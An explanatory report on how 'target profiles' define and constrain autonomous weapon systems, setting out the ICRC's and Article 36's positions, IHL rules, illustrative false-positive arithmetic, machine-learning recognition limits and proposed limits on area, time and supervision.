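# Target profiles in the control of autonomous weapons: the position of the ICRC and the work of Article 36

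## What a target profile is and where the idea came from

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its target profile is the set of conditions that makes it fire, such as a certain pattern of heat, a radar echo or a weight on a pressure plate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Article 36 have done much to bring target profiles into the debate over how to regulate these weapons. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that works to protect the victims of armed conflict and has long helped to prepare new rules of war. Article 36 is a British non-profit organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons.

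In a position paper published in May, the ICRC (2021) defined an AWS as a weapon that, after a person has launched or activated it, triggers a strike in response to sensor information about its surroundings and on the basis of a generalized "target profile". The ICRC uses this term for technical indicators that stand in for a target. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC classes a weapon as autonomous if no person chooses the specific target, and as non-autonomous if a person does, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

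The word "specific" matters here because a captain who switches on a ship's missile defence knows what sort of thing it will shoot at, but does not choose the particular missile or the moment the gun fires. The ICRC counts many weapons as autonomous even though an operator supervises them and can switch them off. Some remote-controlled sentry guns are already close to autonomous, since they pick out human targets by themselves and leave only the decision to fire to a person. The ICRC wrote that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would be enough to let remote-controlled systems of this kind fire on their own.

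The definition focuses on the user because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds people. "Machines don't apply legal rules," as Article 36 (2016) put it. A weapon programmed to hit the heat patterns of armoured vehicles carries out a process, and a commander has to anticipate its results when judging whether the attack is lawful. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the most important rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation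 to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three rules apply to an "attack", which the law defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Somebody has to make the judgements these rules require about a target, and with an AWS, that person must make them before there is any particular target.

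States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Since 2016 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles without specifying which weapons the principles covered. Among the principles are that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

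### Force applied to a place, and force applied to a kind of thing

The discussion paper *Target Profiles*, which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36 in August 2019, sorts weapons by what the commander has to specify. The commander stipulates "where and when" force will occur with some weapons, but with others specifies only a "what", and the weapon's sensors determine the time and place.

An ordinary artillery shell belongs to the first group. The gunners believe that an enemy position lies at certain coordinates, and they send the shell there at a certain time. The weapon needs no description of the target, which could be anything that somebody can locate. The intelligence may be faulty, the shell may fall short, and a computer may well have done the aiming, but a person has still decided that force should land at that place and time. Moyes also includes in this group weapons with a sensor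 that sets off the charge at the last moment, because the flight path makes the sensor reading inevitable and the sensor therefore plays no part in selecting the target.

Sensor-fused munitions belong to the second group, even though the same gun can fire them. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes how two of them, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, work. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. The munition's sensors search that area for an object that matches set parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition strikes the first object that matches, without further input from the commander.

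A ship's missile defence and a landmine also work this way. The defence system compares radar returns with the signature of an incoming missile and fires faster than a person could. The mine may lie in the ground for years before it compares the load on its plate with a threshold, perhaps ten kilograms. Moyes calls this common sequence the sensor-analysis-force process. Sensors produce data, a machine analyses them, and force follows if they match the profile. This all happens within some limits of space and time, with no human step. In a pressure mine, the "analysis" amounts to the compression of a spring. The parts do not have to be in the same device, so a surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile battery elsewhere could together form one such process.

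Moyes describes a case between the two groups in an endnote. A person picks out a particular object, or at least a particular sensor reading of it, such as one radar return, and the missile follows that signal until it hits. The person chooses the target but does not fix the time and place of impact, because the target may move. A homing missile of this sort is not autonomous by the ICRC's test. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, states that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself bring a weapon within the definition.

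Calling a weapon a "homing missile" does not determine whether it is autonomous, though. The ICRC's list of autonomous weapons in service includes certain missiles for use against warships and tanks. Two missiles with much the same seeker can be classified differently, depending on whether a person chose the target before the seeker took over.

The division is also not always sharp. Suppose a commander sends a munition with a profile for warships over a patch of open sea that she knows holds one enemy warship and nothing else. She has formally chosen a "what", but in practice she has come close to choosing a particular ship. As the search area shrinks around a single known object, applying force to a "what" gradually becomes applying it to a "where". Moyes's groups are still useful for describing what kind of knowledge a user lacks, but how much the user lacks depends on the area, the time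 and whatever else is there.

### How the term came into use

Article 36 had the idea of a target profile before it settled on the name. In a 2013 memorandum to CCW delegates, it wrote of "proxy indicators", features such as an object's shape or infrared emissions that a weapon's designers use to stand for the intended target. It asked states which characteristics they would accept as indicators of a target, and what else those characteristics might capture. According to Moyes, many of the group's papers from 2015 and 2016 used "proxy data" for what he later called a target profile. Article 36 was already using the later word in a background paper of April 2016, which said that a commander needs to know the target "profiles" of a weapon, meaning the types of object that it will identify as targets, "whether these are the commander's intended targets or not".

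That same month Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, spoke at a CCW expert meeting in Geneva. She distinguished systems that apply force to a "what" from systems that apply it at a "where and when", and Moyes credits her remark as an inspiration for his own division. In a briefing for delegates at that meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued that control depends on predictable technology and on what the user knows about the technology, the outcome sought and the context.

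The term entered the GGE's discussions in March 2019, when the United Kingdom told the group that one possible constraint on a machine would be to limit the "target sets or profiles" it could attack without additional human input. In June the GGE's chair circulated draft conclusions that listed target profiles, tasks, time-frame and area of movement among the operational constraints that could make a weapon more predictable. The draft added that such constraints would not generally be enough on their own to ensure compliance with IHL. Arms makers used the term too. Moyes cites a July 2019 trade report on a remote weapon station for the US Army whose software searches the field of view for known target profiles and highlights them for the shooter. A weapon that uses target profiles is autonomous if a match alone triggers the use of force, but here a soldier still decides whether to fire.

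Moyes did not invent the term. He notes in his August paper that the CCW had adopted it without discussing it in any depth. Britain had treated the profile as one of several settings that a commander might adjust. Moyes proposed using it to help define the weapons at issue and making it subject to rules. States could prohibit some kinds of profile and require users to understand the rest.

How the term reached the ICRC is less clear. Part of the ICRC's definition predates its use of the term. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2019) already attributed the unpredictable consequences of autonomous weapons to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and the timing of the strike. The test of whether a person chooses the target also appeared in a 2019 ICRC report on contemporary armed conflicts. The joint report by Boulanin and colleagues refers repeatedly to target profiles. It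 cites Moyes's paper, though in discussing the ethics of encoding people as targets, and Moyes had attended the Stockholm workshop that led to the report.

The ICRC's 2021 position gives no source for the term. It cites Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note that describes algorithms sorting sensor data by "pre-encoded profiles of targets", but only as an example of civil society's concerns about attacks on persons. The ICRC's staff therefore knew Article 36's work, but they could equally have taken the term from the British statement, the chair's draft or the arms trade, and these documents don't show where they got it.

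### Automatic or autonomous?

A definition built on profiles takes in a great many weapons, and armed forces have used some of them for decades. The ICRC's list of 2021 included:

- air defence systems on warships and at military bases, which strike incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds;
- "active protection" systems, which do the same for tanks;
- loitering weapons, which circle over an area and have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles;
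- certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions for use against warships and tanks.

It added that mines had "also been described as crude AWS". AWS appeal to commanders because they react faster than people, keep an enemy out of an area without soldiers to watch it, and continue an attack when jamming has cut the radio link. They also let a few operators field large numbers of unmanned systems.

In a joint statement of April 2018, France and Germany said that the subject of the CCW discussions was limited to "fully autonomous weapons, which do not exist to date". France repeated in a working paper that August that no fully autonomous lethal weapons existed. Germany insisted on a proper distinction between automation and autonomy. In March 2019 it said that an autonomous system would evaluate a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals", and would reason and decide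 on the best approach. Mines and missile defence systems do not do this. Switzerland had taken the opposite view in August 2018, arguing that technical sophistication was not the defining characteristic, because a weapon could be simple and "unintelligent" in design yet highly autonomous in selecting and attacking targets.

States that separate automatic from autonomous weapons argue that the automatic kind behaves more predictably. Moyes accepts that differences in predictability are important, but he objects that the states that wanted a narrower subject excluded some systems before describing the whole class. Automatic and autonomous weapons run the same sensor-analysis-force process, and without a description of that class, nobody could see which systems were being left out or why they should escape attention. Once the class is described, states can debate which of its members to ban,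 and that debate can include the German concern about weapons that set their own goals. Such a weapon would in effect create its own target profile, and Moyes suggests that states could prohibit profiles that a system creates or changes during use.

This seems logically right, but it does less to address some states' fear that a wide definition will cover weapons they already own, which Moyes himself suspects is the underlying political worry. That fear is reasonable because, although a wide definition bans nothing by itself, the ICRC wants binding limits on every weapon that falls within it, including ships' missile defences.

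A more serious problem with the narrow definition is that a treaty confined to "fully" autonomous weapons would mostly forbid what nobody intends to build. According to Boulanin and colleagues, military experts told the GGE that armed forces see no use for such weapons because commanders will always want some form of control. More sophisticated weapons also haven't been consistently more dangerous. Anti-personnel mines are among the simplest weapons in the broader class of autonomous weapons, and the harm they did led states to ban them by treaty in 1997.

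### The definition of 2026 and the ICRC's recommendations

The ICRC's paper of March 2026 keeps the wide definition and makes it firmer. The definition still covers weapons that, after activation by a person, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, in response to sensor readings and on the basis of a generalized target profile. The paper now specifies what the sensors may measure, including heat, light, movement, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. Its example of a profile is the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It states that such weapons "may, but need not" rely on artificial intelligence. Mines, which the 2021 paper mentioned indirectly, now match the definition directly.

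The paper does not cover autonomy in navigation alone, or locking on to a target that is already defined. It also excludes software that advises a human decision-maker, even if that software uses artificial intelligence.

In the 2021 wording, the user does not choose, "or even know", the specific target. The executive summary of the 2026 paper keeps that phrase, but the body says that users do not choose, and "likely will not know", what will trigger a strike. The softer wording is more accurate because a user can sometimes know the target, as in the case of the commander with a single warship in her search area.

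The ICRC bases three recommendations on this definition, which it made in 2021 and repeats in 2026. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, to prohibit those designed or used to apply force against persons, and to place binding limits on all others. These limits would cover the types of target (for example, allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and missiles), the duration, area and scale of use, the situations of use, and the human supervision that each weapon must have.

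## How a profile decides what is struck, and why its results are hard to predict

The ICRC's first recommendation is to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It starts from the fact that a weapon using a target profile can work exactly as designed and still strike something that neither its engineers nor its user meant to hit. This can happen because of how engineers turn the idea of a target into something a sensor can measure.

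Suppose engineers want a munition that destroys tanks. No sensor can detect "a tank" as such, so they look for signs that tanks usually give off and that a sensor can measure, such as a patch of heat the size and shape of a tank's engine. These signs become the profile. The sensor-analysis-force process then relies on them alone, and anything that matches closely enough sets off the charge. Article 36 wrote in Moyes's paper of August 2019 that the weapon attacks "the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

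In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC lists four conditions on which the result of a strike depends. The profile must describe things that are military objectives, the sensor must collect the necessary information accurately, the software or fuse must trigger the strike reliably, and the strike must hit what the weapon selected. Fog, a software fault or a gust of wind can cause any of the last three to fail, and engineers can measure and reduce such faults. A badly fitting profile is a different problem, because the weapon then strikes the wrong object even though every other part works.

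Moyes illustrates this with landmines. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under a load of more than 10 kg. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but its profile also includes other people, animals and vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg, a load its designers took to indicate a vehicle. Far fewer things match that profile, but in research published by the British group Landmine Action in 2001, sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child, or somebody jumping down from the back of a van, could quite easily exceed 150 kg. A pressure plate measures the downward force at one instant, and a foot presses much harder when landing than when standing.

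The child is a false positive, meaning something that matches the profile but is not an intended target. Designers can reduce false positives by narrowing the profile. A torpedo set to the sound of one particular enemy ship would match almost nothing else. But a very narrow profile is useful against fewer things, and it may miss the intended target if the sensor readings differ slightly from those expected. A crude profile misses fewer intended targets but strikes more things by mistake, so its user has to be more careful about where to use it.

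### Why reliability depends on the place

In a 2003 working paper that Moyes quotes, Russia wrote that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuses that could classify their target with a probability above 0.95. A commander can't tell from this figure how often such a weapon will hit civilians.

The following arithmetic is only illustrative, and its figures describe no real weapon. An area contains *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles. A share *h* of the military vehicles matches the profile, and so does a share *f* of the civilian ones. Assume that the weapon comes across vehicles at random, judges each encounter independently and strikes the first match. The chance that a strike hits a civilian vehicle is then

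*cf* / (*cf* + *mh*).

With eight military vehicles and *h* = 0.9, the results are:

| Civilian vehicles (*c*) | Share that matches (*f*) | Chance that a strike hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 1.4% |

The weapon is the same in the first three rows, and only the traffic changes. To make it as safe among 200 civilian vehicles as among two, its makers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles it falsely matches from one in twenty to one in two thousand.

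Repeated strikes add to the risk. If the 1.4% holds for every strike, ten strikes carry a 13% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle. This underestimates the risk, because it assumes that new military vehicles replace the destroyed ones. Once the weapon has destroyed seven of the eight military vehicles, the next strike has a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and after the eighth, every further match is a civilian vehicle. Errors also tend to come in groups. If one model of delivery van matches the profile, every van of that model probably does, and a town may have many of them.

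A weapon's reliability therefore depends on where and when it is used. A manufacturer can report *h* and *f* for its test conditions, but someone still has to find out what is in the area. According to a 2010 legal commentary that Moyes cites, an attack with SMArt 155 or BONUS munitions is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where civilian vehicles drive among military ones. The commentary added that it was not known what analysis had been done to compare the munitions' target profiles with the heat and shape of common civilian objects.

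The ICRC concludes from this that an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger a strike. On this view, a commander who activates the weapon without ever having asked about *f* breaks the law even if no civilian vehicle passes.

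### Profiles that no one can read

So far the uncertainty has come from the surroundings, because the user knows what matches the profile but not what will turn up. Machine learning adds a separate source, because the user may no longer know what matches. Engineers show a program many labelled images, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly, without anyone specifying which features it should look for. Moyes points out that the things that then cause false positives may have no similarity to the target that a person could notice. A commander who knows that a weapon reacts to engine heat can anticipate that it might strike a bus, but with a learned profile she may have no way to anticipate such mistakes.

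A system that recognises vehicles in radar images can become much less accurate when the surroundings change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in other images from the same scenes, but only 22.8% in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out everything around the vehicle raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar backgrounds had caused some of the errors.

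Shaya also repeated an older experiment on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out and only a thin frame of ground left, a network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground on which each vehicle stood. Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training images were 15 degrees from the tested angle, and 26% when they were 45 degrees away.

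When the training images showed most vehicle types from the tested angle but left out that angle for a few, the network classified most pictures of those few as types it had been trained on from that angle. A weapon trained on many images of enemy vehicles but few of local lorries could produce false positives in the same way, by classifying lorries as enemy vehicles.

These figures are not error rates for a weapon. Choosing among 40 types of vehicle is harder than telling a tank from a car, and 22.8% is still about nine times the accuracy expected by chance. But the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that radar models often do worse when the angle, the sensor or the target's configuration changes.

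Ordinary cameras have similar problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran an off-the-shelf model on vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% and 88% correctly in two of the videos but only 45% in the other. Accuracy depended on the quality of the video. In the images used for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), camouflaged vehicles mostly remained easy to see, but branches and nets hid the details that distinguish similar types. A detector may therefore find a vehicle but misidentify its type.

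### Profiles that change, swarms and enemies

Some systems could go on learning during an attack, which would change the profile after the user had judged the attack lawful but before the weapon fired. Moyes does not object to changing profiles between uses if somebody has approved the new profile and the commander understands it, but he objects to changes that the system makes by itself in operation. States could try to avoid the duty to review new weapons by approving the capacity to change in advance and then arguing that a changed profile is not a changed weapon. He thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review. The ICRC likewise holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning alters how it selects or engages targets.

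In a policy note of November 2019, Article 36 proposed banning both kinds of profile: those built by machine learning in a way that leaves commanders not knowing what will trigger force, and those that change after activation without a commander's approval. Negotiators in Geneva have considered weaker draft wording, under which a system must not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Some participants were uneasy about this wording, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* from early 2026. Their concern was justified, because in the example above a drift in *f* from 0.05% to 0.5% looks trivial but raises the chance of hitting one among 200 civilian vehicles from 1.4% to 12%.

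Swarms are hard to predict for another reason, which is that their weapons react to one another, so the group may behave in ways that no single weapon's program would suggest. The ICRC says that predictions about complex swarms can be based only on probability distributions tied to the expected surroundings, and it doubts that a commander could direct such a weapon or limit its effects as the law requires. It concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

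The word "probability" alone doesn't support that conclusion. Artillery shells also scatter, and gunners plan with tables of the spread. The conclusion depends on whether anyone has measured the distribution under conditions like those of the attack. This would be very difficult for a swarm because the number of possible interactions grows so fast, but the problem differs from that of artillery only in degree.

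Enemies also make measurement harder. The ICRC says that hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), other countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peace. An opponent who works out a profile can copy its signs onto a decoy or remove them from a tank. Testers can reproduce rain and dust, but not every trick that an enemy will think of after seeing the weapon in use.

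### Profiles of things to spare

A weapon that can recognise targets could perhaps also recognise what it must not hit. Delegates in Geneva have often suggested a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. Moyes writes the rule as "target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z", where y and z are profiles of protected things.

His main objection is legal. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise. A list of protected profiles reverses this presumption in practice. Anyone or anything that does not show a listed sign loses the benefit of the doubt, so civilians have to make themselves recognisable to a machine. Such a list could also endanger the red cross and red crescent emblems if people learned that they might stop certain weapons from firing.

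He also expects a second layer of error. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible, so the weapon would fail to identify some of them. It would also hold fire when nobody wanted it to. The user would have to understand two sets of profiles and how they interact.

A filter that can only withhold fire cannot increase the risk to civilians as long as people use the weapon in the same places as before. Suppose that a filter removes four out of five false matches and never spares a tank. Among 200 civilian vehicles, the chance of hitting one falls from 58% to 22%. But if commanders trust the filter enough to send the weapon into an area with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chance returns to 58%. Moyes fears that such features would make force seem acceptable in more situations. He proposes that users estimate civilian harm as if the filter did not exist.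 The filter could then still save lives, but it could not justify an attack that would otherwise be unlawful.

He objects less to a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its line of fire, because aircraft appear on radar in a limited number of ways and a ship's surroundings are comparatively controlled. He would accept this feature as long as the crew did not take it as a reason to leave the system running continuously or to watch it less closely.

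### What a ban on unpredictable weapons would require

The ban that the ICRC proposed in 2021 covers weapons that are too opaque in any normal use. It also covers weapons that may be acceptable in general, when a particular user cannot foresee their effects in a particular place.

The proposal would ban weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because of the "and", a weapon is banned if any one of the three is missing. The executive summary that the ICRC later added to its 2025 paper uses "understood, predicted or explained", which a state could read as banning only weapons that fail on all three counts, although the paper's final recommendations use "and". The difference matters for a weapon whose results are predictable from tests but whose inner workings nobody can explain, which would be banned under "and" but could be allowed under "or".

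"Sufficiently" has no numerical definition. The 2025 paper says that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", enough to tell whether they can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and enough to limit its effects as the law requires. Boulanin and colleagues used almost the same standard, "reasonable certainty", in 2020. Neither text settles whether a 1.4% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is low enough. Many terms in the law of war also lack a number, including "excessive" in the rule against excessive civilian harm. A fixed threshold for a weapon would also be misleading, because the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle changes with the traffic.

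The ban would overlap with customary law, which already forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC holds that weapons with opaque workings can fall under this rule, and says that a treaty would help to clarify which ones do. The ban would therefore add little for states that accept the ICRC's reading of existing law, but it would be a substantial new obligation for states that do not.

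The demand for explanation goes furthest beyond the old rule. The ICRC wants users to be able to say why a weapon struck a particular person or object, so that courts can hold somebody to account for violations. The GGE's draft for a possible agreement, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", but that clause does not mention explanation. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a later version, dated 5 June 2026.

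There is a good case that thorough testing could replace an explanation of how a weapon works. The old rule is about effects, and a user who knows from thousands of trials how often a weapon errs may be better informed than one who understands its mechanism. A pressure mine is easy to explain, yet a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. The ICRC compares using an inexplicable weapon to "blind firing", but the user of a well-tested weapon might know the odds, which a person firing blindly does not. Moyes does not expect a commander to know the sensor values behind a profile, only what they imply in practice, but he insists that testers look beyond the intended targets. Testing a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles would not justify telling commanders that it attacks nothing else.

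Requiring a profile to be explainable may also make it perform worse. The Asser Institute's *New publication* notice (2024) describes work by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers on the trade-off between explainability and performance in weapons that use AI. They use existing IHL principles to give decision-makers a guideline for balancing the two. If an opaque profile produces fewer false positives than a transparent one, a strict ban on opaque profiles could oblige an army to use the weapon that kills more civilians.

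It is hard to verify how often a profile produces false matches. Under a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Testers would therefore need to check about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a false match to show, with that confidence, that fewer than one in 2,000 matches a profile. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in a learned model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that nobody can test all conditions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) points out that a single average robustness score does not show whether a model fails gradually as smoke or foliage covers a vehicle, or suddenly at a certain point.

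A good score also does not show what a network relies on. Shaya compared two networks that both scored 99.1% on the standard military images. With the vehicles blanked out, one still scored 73.3% and the other 79.2%, so the second relied more on the background.

But Shaya exposed the difference with another test, by covering up the vehicle, and did not need to decode the networks' internal numbers. Alblas and colleagues similarly say that testers must learn why a model fails, for example because of certain surroundings. They used AI to group test images and describe what each group had in common, but the results were not yet good enough to automate the task.

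"Explained" could reasonably mean that testers know what sets the weapon off, what misleads it and the conditions in which they tested this. A learned profile might then be allowed against missiles on the open sea, but not over a city where nobody had tested it. If "explained" means a full account of the mechanism, the ban would exclude most current machine learning from target selection, including systems that make fewer mistakes than the weapons they would replace.

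## What human control means when the user does not choose the target

A soldier who fires at a truck controls the attack by looking at the truck and deciding whether to shoot. The user of an autonomous weapon has no particular truck to look at, but she can learn what matches the target profile and limit where, when and how the weapon runs, so that a legal judgement she makes beforehand still holds when the weapon strikes. Article 36 wants people to keep "meaningful human control" over force, which for weapons that use target profiles largely means understanding the profile and setting these limits.

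According to the ICRC, the user must assess at activation whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week, so the ICRC proposes limits that reduce the number of situations the user must assess.

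### The limits and the reasons for them

One of the ICRC's proposed limits would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their status is less likely to change between activation and strike, and because sensors can more easily tell them from civilian objects. In law, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel contributes only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may do so because enemy forces are about to cross it.

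It illustrates this with a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger that weapon. But civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger a weapon that looks for similar trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A sharper camera would not solve this, because a truck looks the same after the soldiers have given it back.

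*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held for 27 legal experts in November 2022. Most of the experts seem to have agreed that autonomous weapons would identify objects that are military by nature more reliably than other objects, on the ground that the status of such objects never changes. But it can change, since destroying a tank that its crew abandoned long ago may offer no military advantage. The ICRC says only that the contribution of such objects to military action is "less variable". Limiting autonomous weapons to these objects would also put some armies at a disadvantage, because an army whose enemy travels in ordinary pick-up trucks could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks.

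Limits on area and duration keep the user's information valid. Suppose a commander has checked that an area contains no civilian vehicles, but one enters every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters is about 10% in the first hour, 63% within ten hours and 91% within a day. If the area is larger and twice as many vehicles enter it, the chance in the first hour rises to about 18%.

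Human control depends on where and for how long the sensor-analysis-force process runs. Article 36 points out that this area can differ from the weapon's range, since a missile might fly a long way and search for targets only at the end. Control also depends on the age of the information used. In March 2019 the ICRC told the GGE that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the strike. A ten-minute search based on last week's reconnaissance would fail that test. Article 36 adds that limits on space and time do not supply information by themselves.

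The number of strikes matters because each one is another chance of a false positive. The size of each strike matters because the user must consider what surrounds the target without knowing where the target will be. She therefore needs to know much more to use a warhead that throws fragments over a wide area than one that fires a single slug of metal into a vehicle. Article 36 thought fixed figures might be arbitrary and preferred a general duty on the commander to control both the number and scale of strikes. The ICRC wants a limit on the number of engagements but names no figure. But states have agreed on a numerical limit before, in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It exempts certain munitions from its ban if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

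Keeping civilians out of the area where the weapon operates removes most of the danger that a poorly fitting profile creates for them. The law on landmines already requires armies to use certain mines only inside a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and fenced or otherwise protected to keep civilians out. But Article 36 notes that, in practice, fences decay, soldiers may have to flee while the mines are still active, and civilians end up with the burden of staying away.

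The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations "where civilians or civilian objects are not present". Taken literally, this is much stricter than the existing proportionality rule, which permits some civilian harm if it is not excessive. It would allow use on the open sea and in some deserts, but almost nowhere on land that has houses or farms. The ICRC presents its limits as grounded in existing law, but a state could fairly reply that this limit adds to that law.

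The last limit is supervision. The duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after activation, so somebody must be able to see what is happening and stop the weapon. Crews of ships' missile defences can do this, although they may not have enough time to judge each shot in the few seconds available. The ICRC asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and otherwise for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. If that mechanism is a timer, it is a weak substitute, because it does not protect people on a bus that arrives before the time is up. The ICRC also argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, or that leaves time to warn civilians, the law may oblige it to use that weapon instead.

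### What counts as one attack

The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to each "attack", so how they apply to a weapon that can strike ten times after one activation depends on how many attacks those strikes count as.

Article 36 argues that an attack must have boundaries in space, time and concept, or requiring human judgement for each attack would lose its meaning. A weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a new human decision, and its user should not combine several distinct objectives into one. A single attack may still include several strikes.

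The ICRC instead treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as an attack, and it holds that this attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Oddly, this means that the user learns only afterwards how many attacks she began. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. It cites the law on landmines, in which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

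Suppose an army sends a weapon with ten small missiles to search for enemy radars for six hours. Under Article 36's approach, the commander might approve an attack on the radars of one air-defence site, but the weapon would need new approval before moving to another site. Under the ICRC's approach, one activation could cover all ten strikes, but only if the commander could judge beforehand that each would be lawful. That judgement may be harder to make for a long mission, since the tenth strike depends on what the first nine have done.

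Both approaches rule out treating the whole six hours as a single attack in which the military gain from early strikes makes up for civilian deaths in later ones. But under the ICRC's approach, if the strikes on radars are part of a concerted attack on an enemy's air-defence system, the user may assess the advantage of each strike in light of that larger attack. Otherwise, she must weigh each strike separately. The ICRC's rule seems more workable for a linked set of targets, but it gives commanders a reason to describe loosely connected strikes as one operation.

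### Whether a class of targets can be "specific"

The law forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Experts convened by Bruun and colleagues disagreed about whether this reading suits autonomous weapons. Some thought the phrase could cover a class of objectives, so that a weapon sent to destroy a certain type of tank would be directed at a specific objective whichever tank of that type it struck. Others pointed to the rule against treating clearly separate objectives in a town as a single one.

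The case for the broader reading is strong. The rule about towns was written for bombardment, and a weapon that strikes vehicles one by one does not obviously break it. Under the narrow reading, sensor-fused munitions and weapons that search for unlocated radars would be unlawful, but neither the ICRC nor most states regard all such weapons as unlawful. The broader reading does not, however, help a commander who has the class "tanks" in mind but does not know what else matches the profile.

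The United States and the United Kingdom go further and argue that existing law permits heavy reliance on autonomous functions. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not prescribe a single form of control. Bruun and colleagues report the US view that a commander may use a weapon to engage targets she did not know of when she activated it, provided that the weapon keeps to its profile and to a set area. If the technology and the circumstances allow, she can exercise her judgement well in advance. Some states add that she has no obligation to stay in control until impact. Software could even improve compliance, for example by showing planners gaps in their information about a target. The United Kingdom argues that military necessity permits autonomous functions that serve a legitimate military purpose, unless another rule of IHL forbids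 them.

The best argument for this flexible standard is that the right amount of human involvement varies with the situation. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles cannot approve each shot, and requiring it to do so could lead to deaths without protecting any civilian. A commander attacking vehicles near a village has more time and far more to check. A detailed treaty could fit one of these cases but not the other.

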